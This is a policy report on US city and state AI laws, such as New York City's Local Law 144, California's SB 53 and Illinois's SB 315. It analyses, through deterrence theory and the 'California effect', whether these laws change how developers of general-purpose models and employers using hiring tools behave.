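# City and state AI rules in the United States and their effect on developers of general-purpose models

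## City and state AI laws and the companies they bind

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence, so cities and states have written their own. Most of these laws are of two kinds. Automated-decision laws govern the use of AI in decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or an apartment. Frontier-model laws bind the companies that train the largest AI models and deal with catastrophic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. New York City passed the best-known law on hiring software, Local Law 144, in 2021. California passed the first frontier-model law, SB 53, in September 2025. It is hard to establish whether either kind of law changes what AI developers do, partly because the laws are new and partly because many of them don't apply to developers.

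A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that can do many tasks and is built into many products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for outside checks depends on where a model is used, since the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails. A law about hiring therefore applies to only one of a model's thousands of uses, and two contracts may separate the company that trained the model from that use.

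### From the model maker to the employer

Suppose a company in San Francisco, the developer, trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm in Ohio, the vendor, buys access and builds a CV screener that sends the model each CV with a job description and instructions, receives a score, and shows recruiters a ranked list. A bank in Manhattan, the deployer, subscribes to the screener and interviews only the people near the top of the list. An applicant near the bottom has dealt with the bank but may never learn the vendor's name, and has almost no way to find out whose model produced the score.

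Local Law 144 requires the bank to obtain an independent bias audit before it uses the screener, renew the audit every year, post a summary of the latest one on its website and tell candidates about the tool (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The San Francisco company has no duties under the law. If the audit shows that the screener ranks women below equally qualified men, the bank can drop the product or press the vendor to fix it. The vendor can rewrite its instructions to the model, rent a different developer's model, or complain to its current developer. Only the complaint has much chance of changing the model, and it is the slowest option.

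Testing an AI tool properly means testing it in the setting where people use it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the organisations that adopt AI rarely have the information they need from the developer to do this.

### Three routes to a developer

California's SB 53 places duties on companies that develop models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not on the businesses that use those models. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, identified this as the new feature of the law. The law, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write and publish a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds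 at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) and the risks of using its own models internally.

The act also requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The act protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation when they report dangers. It does not set a level of danger at which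 a company must hold a model back. The company sets its own thresholds, and it can face penalties if it fails to publish them, misdescribes its compliance, or breaks its own framework.

The second way these laws can affect developers is through their customers. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to require vendors by contract to be transparent, support audits and give notice of changes, and to avoid "black box" tools in places that regulate them. A vendor that has signed such a contract has reason to seek the same terms from the developer whose model it rents. This pressure may well weaken before it reaches the developer, since a small vendor has little leverage over a developer with a vast customer base. An employer that ignores the law puts no pressure on its vendors.

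Colorado has turned part of this commercial pressure into a legal duty. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require the maker of an automated decision tool to give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for human review. The maker must also notify deployers of any material update. In the act, this maker is called the "developer", which in the CV example would ordinarily be the Ohio vendor. The San Francisco company would be covered only under conditions that depend on the act's definitions. When someone sues over discrimination, fault is divided between deployer and developer according to what each did, and a contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void.

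The third route is general law, which requires no AI statute. State consumer-protection acts prohibit unfair or deceptive practices, and a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a developer under them for, say, advertising a chatbot as safer than it is. Public nuisance, an older claim that states and cities used against opioid makers, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Such suits can end in a court order or settlement that changes the product itself, whereas the penalty for breaching SB 53's transparency rules is a fine. The newer statutes preserve this route. SB 53 adds its duties to those under other laws and limits no existing remedy. Colorado's act preserves consumer-protection and product-liability claims, and compliance with the act is no defence to them.

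Cities have fewer ways than states to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so cities cannot use "home rule", their general authority over local affairs, to do so. Los Angeles and Chicago therefore cannot write their own laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city in either state that wants to influence a developer has to work through the developer's customers or the courts.

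### The main laws in December 2026

The table covers the laws that matter most for developers, with Colorado's repealed act beside its replacement. "AG" stands for the state attorney general.

| Law | Adopted | Party it binds | Core duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | December 2021 | Employers and employment agencies | Annual independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones; each day of unlawful use counts separately | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) | In force; enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
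| Colorado SB 24-205 (Colorado AI Act) | May 2024 | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | $20,000 per violation in most cases, under the state's consumer-protection act | AG | Never took effect; SB 26-189 replaces it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | Makers and deployers of automated decision tools | Documentation for deployers; notice, correction and human review for consumers | No figure of its own; the same consumer-protection act applies | AG, usually after 60 days to cure | Starts 1 January 2027, barring delay from a lawsuit by xAI |
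| Illinois HB 3773 | August 2024 | Employers | No AI use with discriminatory effect; notice to employees | No separate cap for AI; remedies of the Illinois Human Rights Act, including damages | State human rights agencies; affected people can also sue | In force since 1 January 2026; detailed notice rules on hold as of June |
| Texas TRAIGA (HB 149) | June 2025 | Developers and deployers | No AI built or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully, incite self-harm or crime, or infringe constitutional rights | $200,000 per violation beyond cure; up to $40,000 a day for continuing ones | AG, after 60 days to cure | In force since 1 January 2026 |
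| California AB 2013 | September 2024 | Developers of generative AI | Public documentation of training data | None in the act | None in the act; general consumer law is the likely path | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | AG | In force since 1 January 2026 |
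| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours and an ownership statement; no whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | AG; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | As SB 53, plus 72-hour incident reports, an ownership statement and an annual outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | AG; the state emergency management agency for missing statements | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |

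Colorado's first AI act was widely known but never took effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes it as one of the first comprehensive state AI statutes, and says its start date moved from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal court challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement about six weeks before the new date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay the new version. No vendor or developer has yet had to comply with either act, so any changes companies have made in response were made in anticipation.

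AB 2013 applies to many more companies than SB 53. According to the digest at the head of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, AB 2013 requires a developer to post documentation of its training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, regardless of model size. Texas's act also applies to small developers, but its main prohibitions require intent, so a company whose model discriminates by accident does not violate them.

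The three frontier-model laws share most of their wording, though New York's act was originally harsher. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the final version adopted California's revenue threshold for a large developer and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes differences that remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting duties by regulation, without new legislation.

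*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit. Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The act does not require the auditor to test a model, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

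The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer counts as large only if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, and a far smaller share for much larger companies. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt it more than the fine. Still, the fines alone are unlikely to decide whether a developer releases a model.

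### A scale for changed behaviour

People often say that a law "works" whether a company has added a page to its website or redesigned a product. This report uses a four-step scale to distinguish such responses.

1. The developer publishes a document, such as a framework, a transparency report or a summary of training data.
2. It changes a process: it tests models it would not have tested, opens an internal reporting channel, hires an auditor, or puts a new approval stage before release.
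3. It changes or withdraws a product. The model refuses requests it used to answer, a feature disappears, a release comes later or not at all in the state concerned.
4. It makes that product change beyond the state's borders, for users whom the law does not protect.

A response counts on the scale only if the developer would not have done the same thing without the law. This condition matters most at the first step. In the opening section of SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, but that reporting was uneven. If a company had a framework in 2024 and posted a similar one in January 2026, that is weak evidence that the law changed its behavior. A company has taken the first step if it had no framework and wrote one, or if it disclosed something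 it had previously withheld.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state and international AI rules up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills in the comparison contains that requirement. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the final texts did not. Because the laws that passed mirror what companies already do, compliance will be high whether or not the laws change companies' behavior.

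Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their most advanced models in those states and everywhere else. This is probably right about paperwork, since a company writes one framework and a reader in Texas can open it as easily as one in California. But the framework is still only a published document, and its being available nationwide is not enough to reach the fourth step. A developer reaches the third step if it adds an age check to its chatbot only for Californians, and the fourth if California's law leads it to add the same check for every American.

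As written, the frontier-model laws require only the first two steps. Illinois comes closest to requiring the third, since from January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Texas's prohibitions do apply to products, but only where the intent requirement is met. For most other changes to a model, a state has to rely on customers' demands, a lawsuit, or a developer's own decision that one version for the whole country is cheaper than two.

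## What theory predicts about obeying a local rule

A company subject to a local rule has to decide whether to obey it and, if so, whether to change its conduct only there or everywhere. The economic theory of deterrence covers the decision to obey, and work on the "California effect", the tendency of one large state's strict rules to become normal practice elsewhere, covers how far the change spreads. Both theories make fairly definite predictions about the AI laws.

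### When obeying costs less

Deterrence theory treats compliance as a comparison of costs. A firm complies when

*pF* + *R* > *C* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance that officials detect a violation, *F* is the fine, and *R* is the reputational damage the firm expects if it disobeys. On the other side, *C* is the cost of complying and *L* is the liability the firm exposes itself to by complying, for instance by giving potential plaintiffs evidence.

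*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers under Local Law 144, puts the theoretical maximum fine for an employer like the Manhattan bank that screens CVs with rented software at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. The exact figure is $1,000 lower because the first day's fine is $500. The total could be higher if the city counted each tool, applicant or job posting as a separate violation, but the study found the law unclear on this.

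Bias Audit USA, one of the few auditors that publish their prices, charges $1,950 for one tool. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026), a guide on the firm's website, says that large firms' complex engagements commonly reach the low-to-mid five figures. That upper figure is rough, because a seller of cheap audits has some interest in making its rivals look expensive. This section uses $30,000 as the price of an expensive audit.

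The table below gives the expected fine, *pF*, for an employer that used an unaudited tool all year, depending on how many days of violations the city charges. The detection rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the expected fine.

| Assumed chance of detection | Full year charged ($547,500) | 30 days charged ($45,000) | One first violation charged ($500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $548 | $45 | $0.50 |
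| 1% | $5,475 | $450 | $5 |
| 5% | $27,375 | $2,250 | $25 |
| 20% | $109,500 | $9,000 | $100 |

If the city imposes the maximum fine, the $1,950 audit pays for itself once the chance of detection passes 0.36 percent, or about one in 280, and the $30,000 audit does so at 5.5 percent. But if the city charges only a single first violation, the bank would owe $500 even if it were certain to be caught, so avoiding the fine would not by itself justify either audit.

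The chance of detection is probably low. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints, and applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. A later state audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Concern for reputation adds little incentive to comply if nobody can tell whether an employer that discloses nothing has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers.

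Complying also costs more than the auditor's fee. An auditor interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023) said that getting usable data from an employer could take a couple of weeks or longer. A lawyer told CFO (2023) that the ten-day notice to candidates could burden large employers, such as hospitals, that have to process many applicants quickly. Employers can reduce the cost by sharing an audit. In testimony recorded in DCWP's *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the payroll company ADP welcomed a rule that lets many employers rely on one audit of the same tool if each contributes data. An employer can also avoid the audit by giving up the tool, so *C* is never more than the tool is worth to it.

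### Why a bad audit can cost more than the fine

A bias audit reports impact ratios. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law. But publishing it would give every rejected woman a statistic to use in a lawsuit under federal law, which can hold an employer liable for unequal results even if it never intended them. The ratio would not settle such a case, but it would help support one.

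Suppose also that publishing the audit raises the chance of a discrimination suit by ten percentage points, and that a suit would cost the bank $2 million in fees and settlement. *L* is then $200,000. Leaving reputation aside, a bank that has already paid for the audit will publish it only if the chance of detection is above about 37 percent, even at the maximum fine. That is roughly a hundred times the chance of detection that justified buying the cheap audit.

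*Null Compliance* notes that legal counsel may advise employers that withholding an audit is less risky than publishing it. Withholding is still risky, because a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain the audit and use it to show that the employer knew about the bias. An employer that suspects its tool is biased may therefore be better off never auditing it, which the study calls "deliberate ignorance". An employer with a good result has much less to fear from publishing it and may even gain from doing so. The theory therefore predicts that few audits will be published and that most of those will be favourable.

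An employer that sees a ratio of 0.7 could instead press its vendor to fix the tool, or switch to another tool, and then publish the better result. The law is meant to work this way, and the theory allows for it when the tool is cheap to fix.

### A million dollars against a developer's revenue

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer at the act's $500 million threshold and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. Whether a fine of that size deters a company depends on which duty it is tempted to neglect.

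Anyone can check online whether a developer has posted a framework, so *p* is close to one for failing to post one. Writing the document costs little, especially for companies that had already published such material, as Lawfare notes Anthropic had. Even a small fine should therefore lead developers to publish frameworks.

A company's failure to follow its framework is much harder to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and leaves detection to the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a release by a week, costing a company at the threshold 2 percent of one week's revenue, or about $190,000. The fine alone would deter the company from skipping the test only if the chance of detection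 were above 19 percent. For a company with forty times the revenue, the same delay would cost $7.7 million, and a single maximum fine would not be enough even if detection were certain. Compliance would then also depend on the company's concern for its reputation and its engineers' own wish to run the test. Illinois's outside audits, which begin in 2028, should make such violations easier to detect.

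Publishing a framework also exposes a developer to liability. The attorney general can more easily enforce a promise to run a particular test within 30 days than a promise of "appropriate" testing. The theory therefore predicts that every developer covered by the rule will publish a framework but word it cautiously, perhaps more vaguely than the earlier voluntary ones.

The same reasoning applies to AB 2013, California's act on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can rarely check a company's description of its data by questioning the finished model, because the model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it. Since outsiders can easily spot a missing statement but not a misleading one, companies have reason to post something and little reason to make it informative.

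Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that developers will keep their revenue or computing power just below SB 53's thresholds. Given these figures, that seems unlikely, because a company with a promising model would not turn away revenue to avoid writing a framework.

### How one state's rule can spread

David Vogel, a retired Berkeley professor, coined the term "California effect". He told Ma and Woods (2022) that the prime example is car emissions. A manufacturer that wants to sell cars in California has to meet the state's limits, and if one production line is cheaper than two, it builds every car to meet those limits.

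Evidence for the "California effect" beyond cars is weaker than its fame suggests. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what American states' pollution rules cost between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. For cars, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. California's car rules also depended on a special exemption from Congress, and the state has no comparable protection for its AI laws.

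In *Exporting Standards*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2014) sets out when such spreading should happen. She was explaining why companies follow European Union rules worldwide, but meant the conditions to apply to any jurisdiction. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The company's product or conduct must also be "non-divisible", meaning that treating one place differently is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive.

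Dow, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemical rules, wherever it was sold. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, the companies could not merge in the United States either, because two companies cannot merge on only one continent. Bradford also writes that companies that have paid to meet a strict rule often lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors.

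### A city and a large state

Market size, enforcement capacity and strictness depend on who makes the rule. New York City is a huge job market, and a bank headquartered there will not leave over an audit. But the city may account for only a small part of sales for a vendor with customers across the country, and Bradford measures a market by how much the seller depends on it. American carmakers that sold almost nothing in Europe, for example, could ignore the EU's recycling rules.

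California has more than a tenth of the country's people, and any leading developer would be reluctant to lose them as customers. Commentators also stress that the companies are based there. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI firms in the state, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) names California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. In Bradford's theory the customers matter more, since a company that moved its head office to Texas would still have users in California.

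New York City and California both have limited capacity to enforce their rules. New York City can fine employers within its borders but has no power over a vendor or developer based elsewhere. California does have power over the developer, but a company that breaches SB 53 pays a fine and keeps selling. In Bradford's mechanism, companies adjust because they would otherwise be excluded from the market.

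Neither law is especially strict. Local Law 144 allows any impact ratio, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own danger thresholds. CSIS found that the state laws that passed largely mirror industry practice, so any real effect should be on companies that lag behind that practice.

### A hiring tool and a general-purpose model

Whether the conditions on mobility and divisibility are met depends more on what the rule covers. A job in a Manhattan office is hard to move, but an employer can escape Local Law 144 without moving it, by giving the software's score less weight in its decisions. The same tool may therefore be covered at one employer and not at another. Hiring is also easy to divide, since a recruiter can switch off a CV screener for New York jobs and leave it on for Chicago ones. Bradford uses labour rules as an example of standards that do not spread, because a company can keep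 different hours, holidays and pensions in each country without much trouble.

A general-purpose model is harder to tailor to each state because training one is so expensive that no company would train a separate model for each. A rule about training data or testing before release therefore affects the model everyone gets. But a developer can add a filter, an age check or a warning to the software around the model for users in one state only, provided it can tell where they are. Experience in Europe suggests that companies will do this. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) reports technology firms withholding services from Europeans and blaming EU law, and The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes products that American firms altered only for Europe.

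Concern for its brand and pressure from business customers could still push a developer towards one version. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, notes that some firms keep a single standard for the sake of their brand, because they don't want to tell other customers that their interests count for less. A chatbot that protects only Californian teenagers would invite the complaint that teenagers elsewhere matter less. On business customers, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests in its discussion of the EU's rules that developers may want products built on their models to satisfy certain requirements by default.

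### What would count for or against each theory

| Theory and subject | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, hiring tools | Few employers publish audits while enforcement is weak, and most published ratios are above 0.8 | Employers publish widely, including bad results, with little risk of a fine |
| Deterrence, general-purpose models | Nearly all covered developers post the required documents, in cautious terms | Documents are missing, or developers add precise and costly promises after the law takes effect |
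| California effect, hiring tools | Employers confine any change to New York jobs, and developers change nothing | Vendors or developers alter their products nationwide because of the city's law |
| California effect, general-purpose models | Documents and pre-release tests apply nationwide, while filters and features vary by state | Developers extend one state's product rule to the whole country although splitting is cheap |

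Some of this evidence will be ambiguous. A shortage of published audits fits deterrence theory, but it would also appear if few employers used the tools that the law covers. Mostly favourable results could mean that employers hide the bad ones or that the tools are fair. Finding audits that employers paid for and then withheld would help show which is true. *Null Compliance* also cites research on firms that obey rules that may not apply to them, out of caution or to look better than competitors, so compliance without enforcement would not by itself refute the theory. A change in enforcement would be a better test. If New York City began fining employers that publish nothing and audits appeared within a few months, the threat of a fine would be the likely cause.

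## Whom the hiring and automated-decision laws cover

New York City's Local Law 144 covers some uses of hiring software by employers and employment agencies, but places no duties on the companies that make the software. Laws in Colorado, Illinois and California differ in scope, and some of their rules come closer to covering developers of general-purpose models.

### New York's definition of a hiring tool

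Local Law 144 applies to an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became the law, defines an AEDT as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The law covers a tool only if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

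The council did not define "substantially assist", so DCWP did. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer's use of a tool counts if it meets any one of three tests:

1. The employer relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered".
2. The output is one of several criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other.
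3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

These tests concern the employer's process, so a vendor cannot tell from its own product whether the law covers it.

The rule also requires that a computer, at least in part, choose the inputs and their relative importance in order to improve a prediction or classification. The law therefore doesn't cover a recruiter who types fixed weights into a spreadsheet, but it almost certainly covers a language model, because training sets the importance of the model's inputs. A ranking counts as a simplified output, and one of the rule's examples is a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job description. The output of software that only translates or transcribes does not count. A chatbot that writes a neutral summary of each CV is harder to classify, since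 a summary is neither a score nor a transcription.

The tool does not have to make the final hiring decision. In the rule's example, an employer that uses software only to screen CVs early on still needs an audit. But the law applies only if the person screened has applied for a specific position. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that an employer can scan a bank of CVs or invite people to apply without the law applying.

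### Three employers and one chatbot

Suppose an insurer, a hospital and a publisher each advertise the same office job in Manhattan and receive the same 200 CVs. Each gives the CVs and the job description to the same general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. Each employer will interview 20 people.

The insurer interviews the first 20 people on the list, and nobody reads the other CVs. The ranking is the insurer's only criterion at this stage, so it meets the first test.

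The hospital converts the ranking into a mark out of 100 and gives it 40 percent of the total. A recruiter's reading of the CV and a short written exercise count for 30 percent each. The ranking counts for more than either of them, so the hospital meets the second test.

The publisher uses the same criteria but gives the ranking 30 percent and the other two 35 percent each, so its use of the ranking meets neither of the first two tests. It would still fail the second if all three criteria had equal weight, because the ranking must have more weight than any other criterion.

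| Employer | Role of the chatbot's ranking | Test met | Employer's duties | Chatbot developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Only criterion | Sole reliance | Audit, publication, notice | None |
| Hospital | 40 percent, the largest share | Greatest weight | Audit, publication, notice | None |
| Publisher | 30 percent, the smallest share | None, unless the ranking overrules another conclusion | None | None |

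The ranking can still decide who gets an interview at the publisher. If Ana scores 80 and Ben 65 with both the recruiter and the written exercise, but the chatbot gives Ana 20 and Ben 80, Ana's total is 62 and Ben's is 69.5. Ben then ranks above Ana, even though she scored higher on both other criteria. Her lawyer could argue that the chatbot overruled them, which would satisfy the third test. The publisher would answer that it reached no conclusion until it had added up all the marks, so there was nothing to overrule. The rule doesn't settle the point, but its drafting history favours the publisher.

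The chatbot's developer has no duties under the statute in any of the three cases. The statute forbids "an employer or an employment agency" to use an unaudited tool, and according to DCWP's answers to common questions, the vendor that created a tool is not responsible for auditing it. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who violates the law, but selling access to a model does not violate it. The developer would have duties only if it screened applicants for its own New York office.

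The audit also requires little from the developer. The auditor needs only a list of outcomes and the applicants' own demographic answers to calculate the impact ratios, so nobody has to examine the model. The rule on shared audits leaves unclear whether one chatbot with two different sets of instructions is one tool or two. The hospital could also cut the ranking's weight from 40 percent to 33, which would be cheaper than an audit and would take the hospital outside the law's scope.

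### How the definition narrowed

The change that mattered most to software makers came before DCWP wrote any rules, when the version of the bill that passed in 2021 moved the duty to audit from sellers to employers and employment agencies. National Law Review's *Mandatory “Bias Audits” and Special Notices to Job Candidates* (2020) describes the original bill, introduced on 27 February 2020, as regulating the sale of hiring tools. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), the seller would have had to show that its tool had undergone a bias audit in the past year, offer the buyer an annual audit at no extra cost, and warn the buyer that the law applied. Employers would mainly have had to notify candidates.

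The first bill applied to companies that sell products for filtering job candidates, such as the Ohio vendor. It probably would not have covered a company that only rented out a general-purpose model. But a vendor that had to audit its product before every sale would have had more reason than it does now to complain to its model supplier about a bad result.

DCWP published its first draft rule in September 2022. The draft's third test covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, as quoted in Seyfarth's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). A month later BSA, a software trade group, asked the city to delete "or modify". BSA's *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection’s* (2022) proposed rules argued that "substantially assist or replace" sets a fairly high threshold, and that an output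 that only contributes to or modifies a decision does not meet it. BSA's listed members included Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Workday, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The second draft, in December 2022, left the words out. DCWP said only that it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", and did not name the comment that persuaded it. BSA had asked for this deletion and welcomed it in its *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's* (2023) revised rules. BSA's request is the clearest documented reason for the change, though it may not have been the only one.

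Before the deletion, the September wording would very probably have brought the publisher under the law, because the chatbot's marks modified the result that the recruiter and the exercise would have produced. *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023), a submission by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned of "a loophole that could swallow the law", because employers could call a tool's outputs recommendations and leave a manager to approve them without much thought.

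Another change settled who counts as a candidate. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which advises employers, had asked DCWP to replace the loose terms "individuals" and "applicants" with "candidates for employment", meaning people who have applied for a specific job. Seyfarth later reported that the city had accepted the change. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the narrower language leaves out software that decides who sees a job advertisement.

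DCWP rejected other industry requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Feedback Letter to NYC DCWP* (2023) asked the city to remove the second and third tests and to exempt automated searches of CVs for qualifications. With those changes, the law would not have covered the hospital, and perhaps not the insurer. DCWP kept all three tests. It also refused requests from BSA and the payroll company ADP to let a firm's own staff conduct the audit, which the September draft had appeared to allow.

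In its final rule of April 2023, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) broadened the law by removing a requirement from its definition of machine learning. Both drafts had counted software as machine learning only if its makers refined it through cross-validation (checking a model repeatedly on parts of the data held back from its training) or with training and testing data. In the department's *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, pointed out that this step is good practice but optional. A vendor could have skipped it and avoided the law.

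### Arguments about a narrow definition

Employers argued for a narrow definition mainly on the grounds of uncertainty and cost. In its comments, Seyfarth complained that broad terms left employers guessing which programs needed an audit, and gave background checks as an example of something the council had presumably not meant to cover. The firm argued that if every recruitment tool needed an audit, employers would face "crippling costs" or go back to manual screening. It also asked the city to postpone enforcement, warning that some employers might otherwise avoid considering city residents.

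The volume of applications gives the cost argument some force. On the city's page for the rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one fiscal year, about 29 per post. It said it could not process them effectively without data analytics. But its specific complaint was about the ten-day notice period, and a shorter period would have met that complaint without narrowing the definition.

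The worry that the law might cover ordinary software is a weaker reason for the three tests, because the statute already lists spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters as examples of tools it does not cover. The exclusion is awkwardly worded, since it describes tools that do not support decisions or materially affect people, and a spreadsheet that ranks applicants does both. But DCWP's technical test excludes most such spreadsheets because a person, not the computer, set their weights. The city could therefore have protected ordinary office software without considering how much weight an employer gives to a score.

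HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023) counted seven of the ten speakers at the January 2023 hearing as critics of the definition's narrow scope. Council Member Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for the law, testified that human judgement always plays some part in hiring, so a rule aimed at tools that replace or overrule people wouldn't reflect how employers work. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, an auditing company that would gain from a broader rule, said that employers buy these tools because they expect substantial assistance.

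Some critics overstated their case. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of a local chapter of the National Black MBA Association, told the hearing that the draft covered only employers that had handed hiring over to computers entirely. That ignores the second test, under which the hospital is covered even though a recruiter reads the CVs. The research institute Data & Society argued more carefully in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that most tools sort and score candidates while people make the final choice, so most applicants who receive a score would have no protection. DCWP's CV-screening example partly answers this, because screening is itself a covered decision. But screening is covered only where the score is the sole or most heavily weighted factor at that stage, and neither side gave a figure for how often it is.

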